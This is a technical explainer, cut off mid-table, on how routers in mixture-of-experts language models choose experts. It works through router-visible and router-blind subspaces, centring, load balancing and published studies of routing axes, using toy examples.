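# Routing axes in mixture-of-experts language models: finding and testing directions that sort inputs

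## How a router chooses experts, and what a routing axis is

In a mixture-of-experts language model, only a small part of the network processes each piece of text, which saves computation. Many of the model's layers contain a set of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router, which picks a few experts for each piece. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one piece of text, according to its model card. Large models usually have this design. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked models with disclosed architectures on the comparison site Artificial Analysis were all mixture-of-experts models.

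The router's choices vary by input, and anyone who runs an open model can record them. Researchers have searched these choices, and the values used to compute them, for directions that separate one language from another, harmful requests from harmless ones, or one kind of reasoning from another. A routing axis is such a direction, though the phrase is descriptive and not an established term. Papers on the subject describe control subspaces, routing signatures or expert paths, which are related but not identical.

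### From a token to a choice of experts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers called its hidden state, *h*. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, passes the hidden states through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's hidden state separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and adds a learned router (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, *Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026).

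The router is a matrix *W* with *E* rows, one for each expert, and *d* columns. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one score per expert:

*g* = *Wh*

The *E* numbers in *g* are the router logits. Each is the dot product of one row of *W* with *h*, so an expert scores highly when the hidden state points in roughly the direction of its row. Top-k selection then picks the *k* experts with the highest logits, and only those experts process the token. Every mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and repeats the procedure for every token, so two tokens in one sentence can go to different experts, as can the same word in two contexts.

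The vector that enters the router is usually a normalised copy of the model's running state. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open models that apply normalisation before each mixture-of-experts block. A direction measured before normalisation does not carry over unchanged to the vectors after it, which matters when reproducing a published axis. Here, *h* always means the vector that the router multiplies.

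Ye and colleagues list the dimensions of six open models, and three of those models appear below. Their layer and expert counts for the first two match what Qwen (2025) and OpenAI published. The last column is the number of layers times the number of experts.

| Model | Layers with experts | *d* | Experts per layer (*E*) | Active per token (*k*) | Layers × experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 6,144 |
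| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 768 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 1,024 |

Routers hold a tiny share of a model's weights. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each router has 128 × 2,048 = 262,144 weights, which adds up to about 12.6 million over 48 layers, or 0.04% of the model. Routers can still choose among many sets of experts. At each layer, gpt-oss-20b picks four of 32 experts, which allows 35,960 different sets, and Qwen3-30B-A3B picks eight of 128, which allows about 1.4 trillion.

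### Gate weights, shared experts and load balancing

Selected experts do not contribute equally. Each one's output enters a sum with its own gate weight, and models usually compute the gate weights with softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers adding up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*g*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*g*ⱼ)

Some models apply softmax to all *E* logits and use the selected values directly, so the gate weights add up to less than 1. Others then rescale the selected values so that they add up to 1. gpt-oss applies softmax only to the selected logits, which gives the same weights as rescaling because the common denominator cancels. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also lists the sigmoid as an option, which maps each logit separately to a value between 0 and 1.

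Softmax and the sigmoid both preserve the order of the logits, so the choice of experts depends on *g* alone. Only the differences between logits affect this choice, so adding 10 to every logit leaves the ranking unchanged. It also leaves the gate weights unchanged under softmax, but not under the sigmoid. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) use this dependence on differences to isolate the control subspace, the set of hidden-state directions that can change logits relative to one another.

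Some architectures add shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's scores. GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have them; Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b do not. Because shared experts are always active, their participation cannot distinguish one input from another, and a record of routing choices omits what they compute.

Load balancing is the set of training measures that keep all experts in use. Without it, routers tend to collapse and send most tokens to a handful of experts (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026, *MoE Routing Testbed*). A common remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. To compute it, one multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by its average softmax probability, sums over the experts and multiplies by *E*. The penalty grows when the same few experts are high on both counts. Falke and colleagues compared four balancing methods and found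 that the choice of method mattered less than the span of text over which the balancing applied. If the tokens of a single passage must spread evenly over the experts, closely related tokens go to different experts. This pushes the expert counts of every passage towards the same flat profile, which leaves fewer differences between passages from which to find an axis. Qwen trained its Qwen3 models with balancing over the whole batch.

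Another remedy changes the selection rule. Training raises a bias for each underused expert, and the router selects experts by logit plus bias. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes a router with 64 experts in which top-k operates on *g* + *b* rather than *g*. The experts with the highest logits are therefore not always the ones that run, so a study has to report whether it recorded the logits with or without the bias.

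### A router small enough to work by hand

Take a router with three experts and hidden states of three numbers. Its rows are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and a token arrives with *h* = (3, 1, 5). The logits are

- expert 1: 2×3 + 0×1 + 0×5 = 6
- expert 2: 0×3 + 2×1 + 0×5 = 2
- expert 3: 1×3 + 1×1 + 0×5 = 4

With *k* = 1, the router selects expert 1. The routing margin, the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest unselected one, is 6 − 4 = 2. Softmax over all three logits gives about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. With *k* = 2, the router would select experts 1 and 3 and rescale their gate weights to about 0.88 and 0.12. A balancing bias of 3 on expert 3 would change the selection scores to 6, 2 and 7, so the router would select expert 3 at *k* = 1 even though its logit is still 4.

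In terms of logits, the axis "expert 1 minus expert 2" is the list (1, −1, 0), and the token's score on it is 6 − 2 = 4. A positive score means that the router ranks expert 1 above expert 2, and the size of the score measures by how much. The same axis can be written as a direction in hidden-state space. Subtracting the second row of *W* from the first gives (2, −2, 0), and its dot product with *h* is also 2×3 − 2×1 = 4.

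### The same idea in three spaces

In general, a routing axis is a list of weights, one for each coordinate of an input's vector. Multiplying each coordinate by its weight and adding the products gives the input a single score. The information in that score depends on which vector is used, and researchers have used three kinds.

**Hidden states.** An axis in this space is a list of *d* weights (2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and each score is for one token at one layer. The hidden state contains everything the layer's router and experts receive about the token. But a separation between groups of tokens along such an axis may have nothing to do with routing. In the toy router, the third coordinate of *h* enters no logit, so two groups of tokens could differ sharply along it and still be sent to the same experts.

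**Logits.** An axis is now a list of *E* weights. Every logit axis *b* corresponds to a hidden-state axis, *W*ᵀ*b*, as the toy calculation showed with (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0). The score discards whatever *W* does not pass on to the logits, which is useful for studying routing. If the weights add up to zero, the score also discards any shift common to all the logits. Otherwise, it partly reflects their overall level, which has no effect on which experts run. Unlike a list of choices, the logits also show how the unchosen experts scored. For this reason, *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) uses both kinds of record in Qwen3-30B-A3B. It uses the logits before selection to identify what kind of reasoning is under way, and indicators of 0 or 1 after selection to identify which experts took part.

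**Usage vectors** summarise a whole prompt or answer by how often each expert at each layer was active. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, counts the activations of each expert in OLMoE, divides each count by the total for its layer, and joins the 16 layers into one list of 16 × 64 = 1,024 numbers. An axis assigns a weight to each of these numbers. *Beyond the Trace* (2026) uses ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, to map expert usage onto 64 scores for reasoning concepts. Each concept's list of fitted weights is an axis in usage space.

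Values from different papers are comparable only if they are normalised the same way. Under Avinash's definition, an evenly used expert in OLMoE has the value 1/64. Dividing by the number of tokens would instead give 8/64, because eight experts run per token. But the paper's approximation for random routing, *k*/*E*, uses the per-token convention.

Usage vectors are the easiest of the three to collect and cover all layers together, but they lose the most. Selection is a step function of the logits; in the wording of *ProbMoE* (2026) it is "piecewise-constant" and changes only where two experts swap rank. Three tokens in the toy router make the loss visible, with *k* = 1 and the axis (1, −1, 0) applied first to the logits and then to the 0-or-1 record of choices:

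| Hidden state | Logits | Expert chosen | Score from logits | Score from choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 5) | 6, 2, 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 2.9, 5) | 6, 5.8, 5.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (2.9, 3, 5) | 5.8, 6, 5.9 | 2 | −0.2 | −1 |

The router chose expert 1 for both of the first two tokens, by a wide margin for the first and only narrowly over expert 2 for the second, but the record of choices doesn't show this difference. The last two tokens have almost the same hidden state but go to different experts. The router never chooses expert 3. Its row is the average of the other two rows, so its logit always lies between theirs, and with *k* = 1 it can at best tie. With *k* = 2 the router would choose it for every token. In both cases its count is constant and carries no information about the input.

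Counting expert use over a text loses more information. The three tokens together give the usage vector (2/3, 1/3, 0), which does not record their order or which of them went to expert 2. With several layers, the counts also drop the link between a token's expert at one layer and its expert at the next, which an expert path preserves. Counts are coarse for short texts. In OLMoE, 32 tokens produce 256 activations per layer, an average of four per expert. Adding up routing weights instead of counts reduces the loss. *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free* (Li and Zhou, 2024) does this and joins the weights of all layers into one vector per input. Weights distinguish an expert that dominated the sum of expert outputs from one that barely contributed to it. But keeping only the gate weights of selected experts still gives a zero to an expert that narrowly missed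 selection.

Hidden states and logits describe single tokens, so scoring a whole prompt requires a rule for combining them, such as using the last token or averaging across tokens. *Routes of Reasoning* averages within each annotated segment of the model's reasoning and keeps the layers separate. Usage vectors must also keep layers separate, because expert numbers are arbitrary labels and expert 7 at one layer has no particular connection to expert 7 at the next.

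### Two questions about any axis

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in six models that single experts mostly serve several domains. The simpler approach of looking for the one expert that handles, say, medicine therefore rarely works. An axis can combine many experts, or weigh one against another, so it can pick up a pattern that no single expert shows.

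The same freedom makes axes easy to define, since any two experts give one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 8,128 pairs of experts at each layer, or about 390,000 over its 48 layers, and combining three or more experts gives still more axes. With so many candidates, some will appear to separate two small groups of prompts by luck. So the first thing to ask about a routing axis is how someone found it, including which labels they used, if any, how many prompts they used, and how they checked it on new ones.

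We also need evidence that the model uses a routing axis. Avinash trained a classifier to tell prompts about code, mathematics, stories and facts apart using only their expert-usage vectors, and it classified 92.5% of held-out prompts correctly. This shows that expert usage differs between the four categories, but not that the differences affect the model's answers. Avinash calls the analysis correlational because the study measured routing without changing which experts ran.

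## Which directions the router can read

Part of the evidence that a model uses an axis comes from the router's weights, without any experiment. A router multiplies the hidden state *h* by a weight matrix *W* to get the logits *g* = *Wh*, so a change to *h* that leaves *Wh* the same cannot change which experts run at that layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, *W* has 128 rows and 2,048 columns, so *h* can change along at least 1,920 independent directions without affecting the logits. Ye and colleagues split every hidden state into a part that can affect the router's choice and a part that cannot. Labzin and colleagues remove one further direction, along which all the logits rise together.

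### Splitting the hidden state

The split starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product of three simpler ones:

*W* = *L*Σ*V*ᵀ

The columns of *V* and *L* are perpendicular unit vectors, in hidden-state space and logit space respectively. Each column of *V* is paired with a column of *L*, and Σ holds one positive number, called a singular value, for each pair. Moving the hidden state a distance of 1 along a column of *V* moves the logits along the matching column of *L* by a distance equal to the singular value. The number of pairs is the rank of *W*, which cannot exceed the number of experts.

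Multiplying *h* by *V*ᵀ gives its coordinates along these directions, and multiplying the result by *V* turns the coordinates back into a vector of *d* numbers. The two steps together form the projector *P* = *VV*ᵀ, which gives

*h* = *Ph* + (*I* − *P*)*h*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *Ph* is the router-visible part of the hidden state and (*I* − *P*)*h* is the router-blind component. Multiplying the blind component by *W* shows why it has no effect. The columns of *V* are perpendicular and have length 1, so *V*ᵀ*V* = *I*. Therefore *V*ᵀ(*I* − *VV*ᵀ) = *V*ᵀ − *V*ᵀ = 0, and the blind component adds zero to every logit. The calculation needs only the router's weights, with no data and no labels.

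The toy router with rows (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has two non-zero singular values. They are √6 (about 2.45) for the direction (1, 1, 0) and 2 for (1, −1, 0), with both directions scaled to length 1. These directions span the first two coordinates, so *P* keeps those and sets the third to zero. The token (3, 1, 5) splits into the visible part (3, 1, 0) and the remainder (0, 0, 5). The visible part alone gives the logits 6, 2 and 4, the same as the whole token.

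This guarantee covers only one layer's choice of experts. The chosen experts process the whole hidden state, including the blind component, and their output changes the hidden states that later routers receive. Each later router also has its own *W*, so a direction that is blind at one layer can be visible at the next. A visible direction can also have little effect. One with a singular value of 0.001 is in the visible subspace, but moving along it barely changes any logit.

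### Removing the shift common to all logits

A direction that raises all logits by the same amount *a* is visible, but it changes neither the ranking nor the softmax gate weights, in which the factor exp(*a*) cancels. Labzin and colleagues remove it by subtracting the mean row *w̄* from every row of *W*:

*W̃* = *W* − **1***w̄*ᵀ

Here **1** is a column of *E* ones. Multiplying *W̃* by *h* gives the centred logits, which are the ordinary logits minus their average. The rows of *W̃* sum to zero, so its rank is at most *E* − 1. The row space of *W̃* is the control subspace.

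In the toy router the mean row is (1, 1, 0), which leaves the centred rows (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The token's centred logits are 2, −2 and 0, or 6, 2 and 4 minus their average of 4. A single direction now controls selection:

| Step in hidden-state space | Change in logits | Change in centred logits | Kind of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 2, −2, 0 | 2, −2, 0 | Control |
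| (1, 1, 0) | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Visible, common shift only |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Blind |

The centred toy router has rank 1 rather than the maximum of 2, because expert 3's row is the average of the other two. In four trained models with 32, 64, 16 and 62 experts, Labzin and colleagues measured centred ranks of 31, 63, 15 and 61, each the maximum possible. When they rebuilt the logits from the control subspace alone, every token still went to the same experts and the language-model loss did not change. They use "control" only for this centred subspace, whereas Ye and colleagues use it for the whole visible part.

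The mean row and the common-shift direction coincide in the toy router but generally differ. Take two experts with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean row is (1, 0.5), and a step along it changes the logits by 2 and 0.5. The direction that raises both logits equally is (0.5, 1). So deleting the mean row's direction from the hidden states is not a substitute for centring *W*.

Centring *W* subtracts the average over experts, which is easy to confuse with the average over tokens. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, splits each logit into its value for the average router input and a remainder for the individual token. The first term is the same for every token, but centring *W* does not remove it if it favours some experts over others. This term can be large. In the smaller of Hernanz's two models, inputs to the first router had an average cosine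 similarity of about 0.4 with the optimiser Muon and 0.07 with AdamW (vectors that point the same way score 1). The term cancels when one compares the mean scores of two groups. But if one does not first subtract the mean of the hidden states, a search for the directions along which they are largest may just return the direction of that mean.

### Translating between logit axes and hidden-state axes

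A logit axis *c* translates to the hidden-state axis *W*ᵀ*c*, or to *W̃*ᵀ*c* if *W* is centred. In the toy router, "expert 1 minus expert 3" is *c* = (1, 0, −1), which translates to (1, −1, 0), and the token (3, 1, 5) scores 2 on either axis. If the weights in *c* do not add up to zero, centring *W* has the same effect as subtracting the average weight from each weight.

In the other direction, a step *v* in hidden-state space changes the centred logits by *W̃v*. These two operations do not undo each other. Moving along (1, −1, 0) changes the toy logits by (2, −2, 0) rather than the intended (1, 0, −1), so it raises expert 1 relative to expert 3 but also lowers expert 2's logit. In general, mapping *c* to a hidden-state direction and back multiplies its component along each left singular vector of *W̃* by the squared singular value. Pushing hidden states along an axis found in the logits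 will usually shift experts that had no weight in the axis. The pseudoinverse of *W̃*, which divides by the singular values instead, gives the smallest step that produces a chosen change in the centred logits, if the router can produce that change.

Researchers often find an axis in the full hidden state, and the projector shows how much of that axis the router can respond to. In the toy router, the token (3, 1, 5) scores 3 − 1 + 10 = 12 on the axis (1, −1, 2). The visible part of the axis contributes 2 and the blind component contributes 10.

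The translation also applies to linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a model's internal values. A probe on the centred logits with weights *c* is a probe on the hidden state with weights *W̃*ᵀ*c*. This logit probe can use at most *E* − 1 dimensions of the hidden state, which is 127 of 2,048 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 31 of 2,880 in gpt-oss-20b. Given enough data, a linear probe on the whole hidden state should therefore do at least as well. If the full probe succeeds where the logit probe fails, it must be using something outside the control subspace, which could be the blind component, the common shift or both. A penalty on large weights also affects the two probes differently. The router amplifies directions with large singular values, so the logit probe can use them with smaller weights and a smaller penalty.

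### Coordinates, singular values and variance

The *E* − 1 dimensions have no natural set of axes. Labzin and colleagues write the centred router as *W̃* = *BU*ᵀ, where the columns of *U* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the control subspace. A token's control coordinates are then *x* = *U*ᵀ*h*, and its centred logits are *Bx*. For any rotation or reflection *R*, replacing *U* with *UR* and *B* with *BR* changes the coordinates to *R*ᵀ*x* but leaves the logits the same, because *RR*ᵀ = *I* and so *BRR*ᵀ*x* = *Bx*. Labzin and colleagues call this property gauge invariance and later use it to align the coordinates of different layers.

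In two dimensions, rotating the basis by 45 degrees can change a token's coordinates from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71) without changing the token or the router. A claim that "control coordinate 5 encodes French" therefore depends on the researcher's choice of basis. A claim about an axis does not, because rotating the axis along with the tokens preserves every score, as well as the distances and angles between tokens.

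Singular value decomposition supplies one particular basis, ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, but this is not necessarily an order of importance. In the uncentred toy router, the largest singular value belongs to (1, 1, 0), which has no effect on selection. Centring fixes that case, but a singular value still measures how strongly the logits respond to a step of fixed length, not how far apart real tokens lie. The spread of the logits along a pair of singular directions is the singular value times the spread of the hidden states. A singular value of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives a larger spread (2) than a singular value of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (0.3).

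Directions with a lot of variance also need not matter to the router. Labzin and colleagues compared the control subspace with an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They trained decoders with equal numbers of parameters to recover the router's logits from each. The decoders given the control coordinates recovered between 98.9% and 99.9% of the selected experts. Those given the principal components recovered 79.8% in Granite, 66.9% in OLMoE, 58.9% in an IBM research model with shared experts and 40.5% in Phi-tiny-MoE.

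Ye and colleagues report an apparently different result. For each coordinate of the hidden state, they compared its average absolute value over tokens with the average absolute weight that the router gives it. The correlation averaged about 0.6, with listed values from 0.11 at one layer of GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 at one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They also trained probes on only the 2% of coordinates with the largest average absolute value. In OLMoE, probes on these 40 coordinates predicted the top-ranked expert with 48–57% accuracy at the layers listed, against 2–3% for random sets of the same size. Their conclusion that a few dominant coordinates are sufficient to drive routing seems too strong, because the probes still get roughly half the tokens wrong. Average size also differs from variance, since a coordinate can have the same large value for every token and so not help to tell them apart.

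*E* − 1 is an upper limit, and the logits may vary along far fewer directions. Hernanz cites Li's finding that, in a model trained with Muon, one direction carried 99.5% of the variance of the logits plus bias at the first mixture-of-experts layer. The router at that layer chose four experts per token, and one of them was the same for every token.

### Normalisation, biases and sigmoid gates

This algebra applies to the hidden state after normalisation. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* describes a common method, RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. An axis can be applied to vectors from before normalisation once each of its coordinates is multiplied by the corresponding weight.

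The division is harder to handle because the root mean square depends on every coordinate, including those in blind directions. With all learned weights equal to 1, RMSNorm turns the toy token (3, 1, 5) into roughly (0.88, 0.29, 1.46), and the softmax gives expert 1 a probability of 0.54. Setting the third coordinate to zero before normalisation raises that probability to 0.69. All logits grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. An intervention before normalisation can therefore change the gate weights even along a direction that is blind after normalisation.

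Some routers add a fixed bias to each logit. This moves the points at which one expert overtakes another but doesn't change which directions the router can read. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) makes the same point about groups of inputs. Suppose expert 1's logit exceeds expert 2's by more in one group than in another. A shared bias may change which experts run for both groups, but it shifts both gaps by the same amount, so the difference between the groups stays the same.

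The argument for centring is weaker with sigmoid gates, because adding the same amount to every logit can change the layer's output even when the router selects the same experts. With *k* = 2, the toy router selects experts 1 and 3, whose logits are 6 and 4. Sigmoid scores rescaled to sum to 1 give them gate weights of about 0.50 each. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the selection unchanged but changes the gate weights to 0.81 and 0.19. Softmax would give 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases.

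With a balancing bias, raising all logits equally can also change which experts are selected. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao et al., 2024) selects experts by sigmoid score plus bias and leaves the bias out of the gate weights. Because the bias is added after the sigmoid, an equal rise in all logits does not raise all scores equally. For example, if two experts have logits 0 and −1, and the second has a bias of 0.2, their selection scores are 0.50 and 0.47, so the first ranks higher. Adding 3 to both logits changes the scores to 0.95 and 1.08, so the second ranks higher. A gap of 0.2 between biases is plausible, since Hernanz measured an average gap of 0.194 between the largest and smallest bias in the first mixture-of-experts layer of a small model trained with Muon.

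For such routers, the whole visible subspace is safer to use than the control subspace. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes sigmoid gates with this kind of balancing. GLM-4.5-Air is one of the six models that Ye and colleagues studied, and their uncentred split holds for it without change. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that replaces the sigmoid with another curved function, the square root of softplus, so the same caution applies. The model's first few mixture-of-experts layers choose experts by a fixed formula applied to the token's ID, so they have no *W* and no visible subspace.

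### Does routing ignore language and token identity?

Ye and colleagues used their split to study what kind of information the router reads. They ran about two million tokens of web text through each of the six models and trained separate probes on the visible and blind parts. Probes trained on the visible part predicted the current layer's top-ranked expert about 99% of the time. This confirms that the calculation was right but reveals little about the models, because the visible part determines the logits by construction. A linear probe with the rows of *W* as its weights would score 100% wherever the highest logit decides the choice.

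Probes on the blind component also predicted the top-ranked expert with about 67% accuracy, even though that component cannot influence the router's choice. The blind and visible components are perpendicular, but they are correlated in the data because tokens that are similar in one tend to be similar in the other. A feature found in the blind component may therefore also be present in the visible one.

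In the same paper, Ye and colleagues then probed both components for three surface features: the language of the text, the identity of the token (among the 100 most common) and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind component carried more information about each feature. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrowed towards the first and last. They conclude that these features do not drive the choice of experts in the core of the network.

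But the blind component is also much larger. The counts below assume that each router has full rank:

| Model | *d* | Visible dimensions | Blind dimensions | Blind ÷ visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 1,920 | 15 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 2,848 | 89 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3,968 | 31 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 31 |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 1,474 | 24 |
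| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 1,984 | 31 |

In OLMoE, the difference between the average hidden states of French and English text is a vector with 2,048 dimensions. A random 64-dimensional subspace would contain, on average, 64/2,048 of that vector's squared length, or about 3%. A router whose rows had no relation to language would therefore also leave most of the language information in the blind component. A matched-rank control would repeat the probes on 64-dimensional pieces of the blind component, but the paper's appendix on these probes describes no such control. The matched-rank test by Labzin and colleagues is not a substitute, because it measured how well each subspace recovers expert choices.

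A random subspace may also be the wrong baseline, because training shapes hidden states and routers together. *MoRE* (2026) discusses two earlier studies with conflicting results. In one, training pulled hidden states towards the span of the experts' vectors, which would give the visible subspace a larger share than a random subspace would have. In the other, hidden states and experts' vectors became nearly perpendicular, which would give the visible subspace a smaller share.

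The pattern over depth is better evidence, because the number of visible dimensions is the same at every layer of a model, so size alone cannot explain why the gap widens in the middle. Studies of the routing itself agree with this pattern. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared expert use on translations of the same texts in four models, and found that it differed most between languages in the first and last layers and least in the middle. This was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B, but most languages did not show it in OLMoE, which was trained mainly on English. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) also finds that routing is most similar between languages in the middle layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports that token identity dominates routing in the input layers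 but not in the middle ones.

Routers do still read information about token identity. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text using only the record of which experts gpt-oss-20b selected. A small neural network given one token's selections at all 24 layers identified the exact token 63.1% of the time, from a vocabulary of 201,088. A second network, which used the selections for 32 consecutive tokens, reached 91.2%, though it could also exploit regularities in word order. Selections depend only on the visible part of the hidden state, so the visible parts of the 24 layers must together contain most of the token's identity.

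The result could hold even if the signal at any single layer is weak. One choice of four experts from 32 carries at most 15.1 bits, less than the 17.6 bits needed to identify one of 201,088 equally likely tokens. But 24 such choices carry up to 363 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate the actual total at no more than 206 bits, much of which reflects context rather than the token. They did not test reconstruction from only some of the layers, so the middle layers' contribution is unknown.

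## Why different inputs are routed differently

The router's weights determine which directions in the hidden state affect routing. Where French and English prompts lie along those directions depends on the prompts' hidden states, and therefore on everything the model computes before the router.

### Similar hidden states get similar logits

Because the router is linear, the difference between two tokens' logits is *W* times the difference between their hidden states. Tokens with close hidden states therefore get close logits. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, turn this into a bound, their Proposition 1. They take the hidden states of many tokens, find the *r* directions along which these are largest, and call the projector onto those directions Π. (Π comes from the data, whereas the projector *P* onto the router-visible subspace comes from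 the router's weights.) For any two tokens *i* and *j*,

‖*Wh*ᵢ − *Wh*ⱼ‖ ≤ ‖*W*Π‖ · ‖Π(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖ + ‖*W*(*I* − Π)(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖

Double bars around a vector mean its length. Around a matrix, they mean the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The proof splits *h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ into a part inside the leading subspace and a remainder. The bound follows because the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, and *W*Π cannot stretch the first part by more than ‖*W*Π‖. If hidden states vary little outside the leading subspace, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close within the subspace must have similar logits.

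The bound guarantees that tokens with similar hidden states have similar logits, but tokens with similar logits can have very different hidden states. In the toy router, the tokens (3, 1, 5) and (3, 1, −5) are 10 apart but have the same logits, 6, 2 and 4. To test the bound, Wang and colleagues measured the distances between hidden states and between logits for all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts, at the middle layer of five models. The points formed a triangle in which pairs with similar hidden states had similar logits, while pairs with very different hidden states had either similar or different logits. The paper's abstract calls similar hidden states both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but these results support only "sufficient". The bound is also loose, since the actual differences between logits in DeepSeek-V2-Lite were far below it.

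Tokens with similar logits can also go to different experts. An unselected expert can replace a selected one only if the difference between their logits changes by at least the routing margin *m*, which requires a logit distance of at least *m*/√2. The toy token (3, 1, 5) has a margin of 2 with *k* = 1, so any token within a logit distance of 1.41 goes to the same expert. For a token with a margin of 0.1, a distance of about 0.07 can be enough to change the selected experts.

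Wang and colleagues also compared whole texts, 100 from the general web and 100 mathematical. In all five models, texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Pairs of texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than pairs from the same collection. Some experts may therefore appear to specialise in mathematics simply because mathematical text has different hidden states, and so reaches different experts.

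Hidden states also depend on context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers. Word order matters too. When Wang and colleagues shuffled or reversed the tokens of a text, the router's highest softmax probability fell. Two groups of prompts could therefore differ in their logits merely because one contains more natural text.

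### Load balancing and shared directions

Hidden states at a layer often share a large component, which could send every token to the same experts. Proposition 2 in the same paper describes how a load-balancing loss counteracts this. In the proposition, each hidden state is *h*ᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is the shared part and the individual parts ξᵢ average to zero. The loss is the squared distance between the average softmax probabilities and an even split of 1/*E* per expert.

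When the logits are small, softmax is almost linear, and each probability is about 1/*E* plus the centred logit divided by *E*. Averaging over tokens cancels the ξᵢ and leaves only the centred logits of μ. The loss is then roughly the squared length of this vector of centred logits divided by *E*². It is lowest when μ raises all logits equally, which means that μ has no component in the control subspace. In the toy router, μ = (1, 1, 0) adds 2 to every logit and favours no expert. If μ = (1, 0, 0), it adds 2, 0 and 1, which favours expert 1 for every token. The loss would then push the router's weights to reduce this advantage.

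The proof assumes small logits and a router trained only for balance. Real models are also trained to predict text, so Wang and colleagues expect their routers to shrink the response to the shared direction rather than remove it. They found this pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where tokens' hidden states became more alike with depth but their logits did not after layer 11, and the router's rows had only a small component along the shared direction. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's router also aligned less with the shared direction than with the next two. Trinity-Mini and Moonlight, which are trained without a balancing loss, did not show this suppression.

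However, the first two models used AdamW and the last two used Muon, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the loss from that of the optimiser. Trinity-Mini's hidden states also did not become more alike in deeper layers, so its router had less to suppress.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Proposition 2 could also explain why balancing over small batches erases specialisation. In their explanation, the shared direction changes from batch to batch, which prevents the router from settling on informative directions. They did not train models to test this.

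### How training ties a router row to its expert

An expert, like the router, begins by taking dot products with the hidden state *h*. In current models, an expert has two input matrices, the gate and up projections, and the dot product of each row with *h* is called a preactivation. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) point out in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* that during training, each input row of a selected expert and that expert's row in the router each receive a gradient equal to *h* times some number. This follows from the chain rule, because the gradient of *w*·*h* with respect to *w* is *h*. Under plain gradient descent, these rows therefore accumulate weighted sums of the same tokens' hidden states.

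An unselected expert receives no gradient from the token. In the paper's derivation, its router row receives none either, which is true if the gate weights depend only on the selected logits. If a model applies softmax to all logits and does not rescale the selected weights, the unselected logits still enter the denominator, so their router rows receive some gradient too.

A shared history does not force the weights to align, because the multipliers can differ in size and sign. AdamW also rescales each coordinate, and Ahrac and colleagues accept that alignment is then not guaranteed. They therefore measured it, using the final token of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Among selected experts, higher router logits went with larger preactivations in all three models. The comparison between selected and unselected experts gave a more mixed result. The differences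 below are in standard deviations, averaged over layers:

| Model | Gate: selected minus unselected | Up: selected minus unselected |
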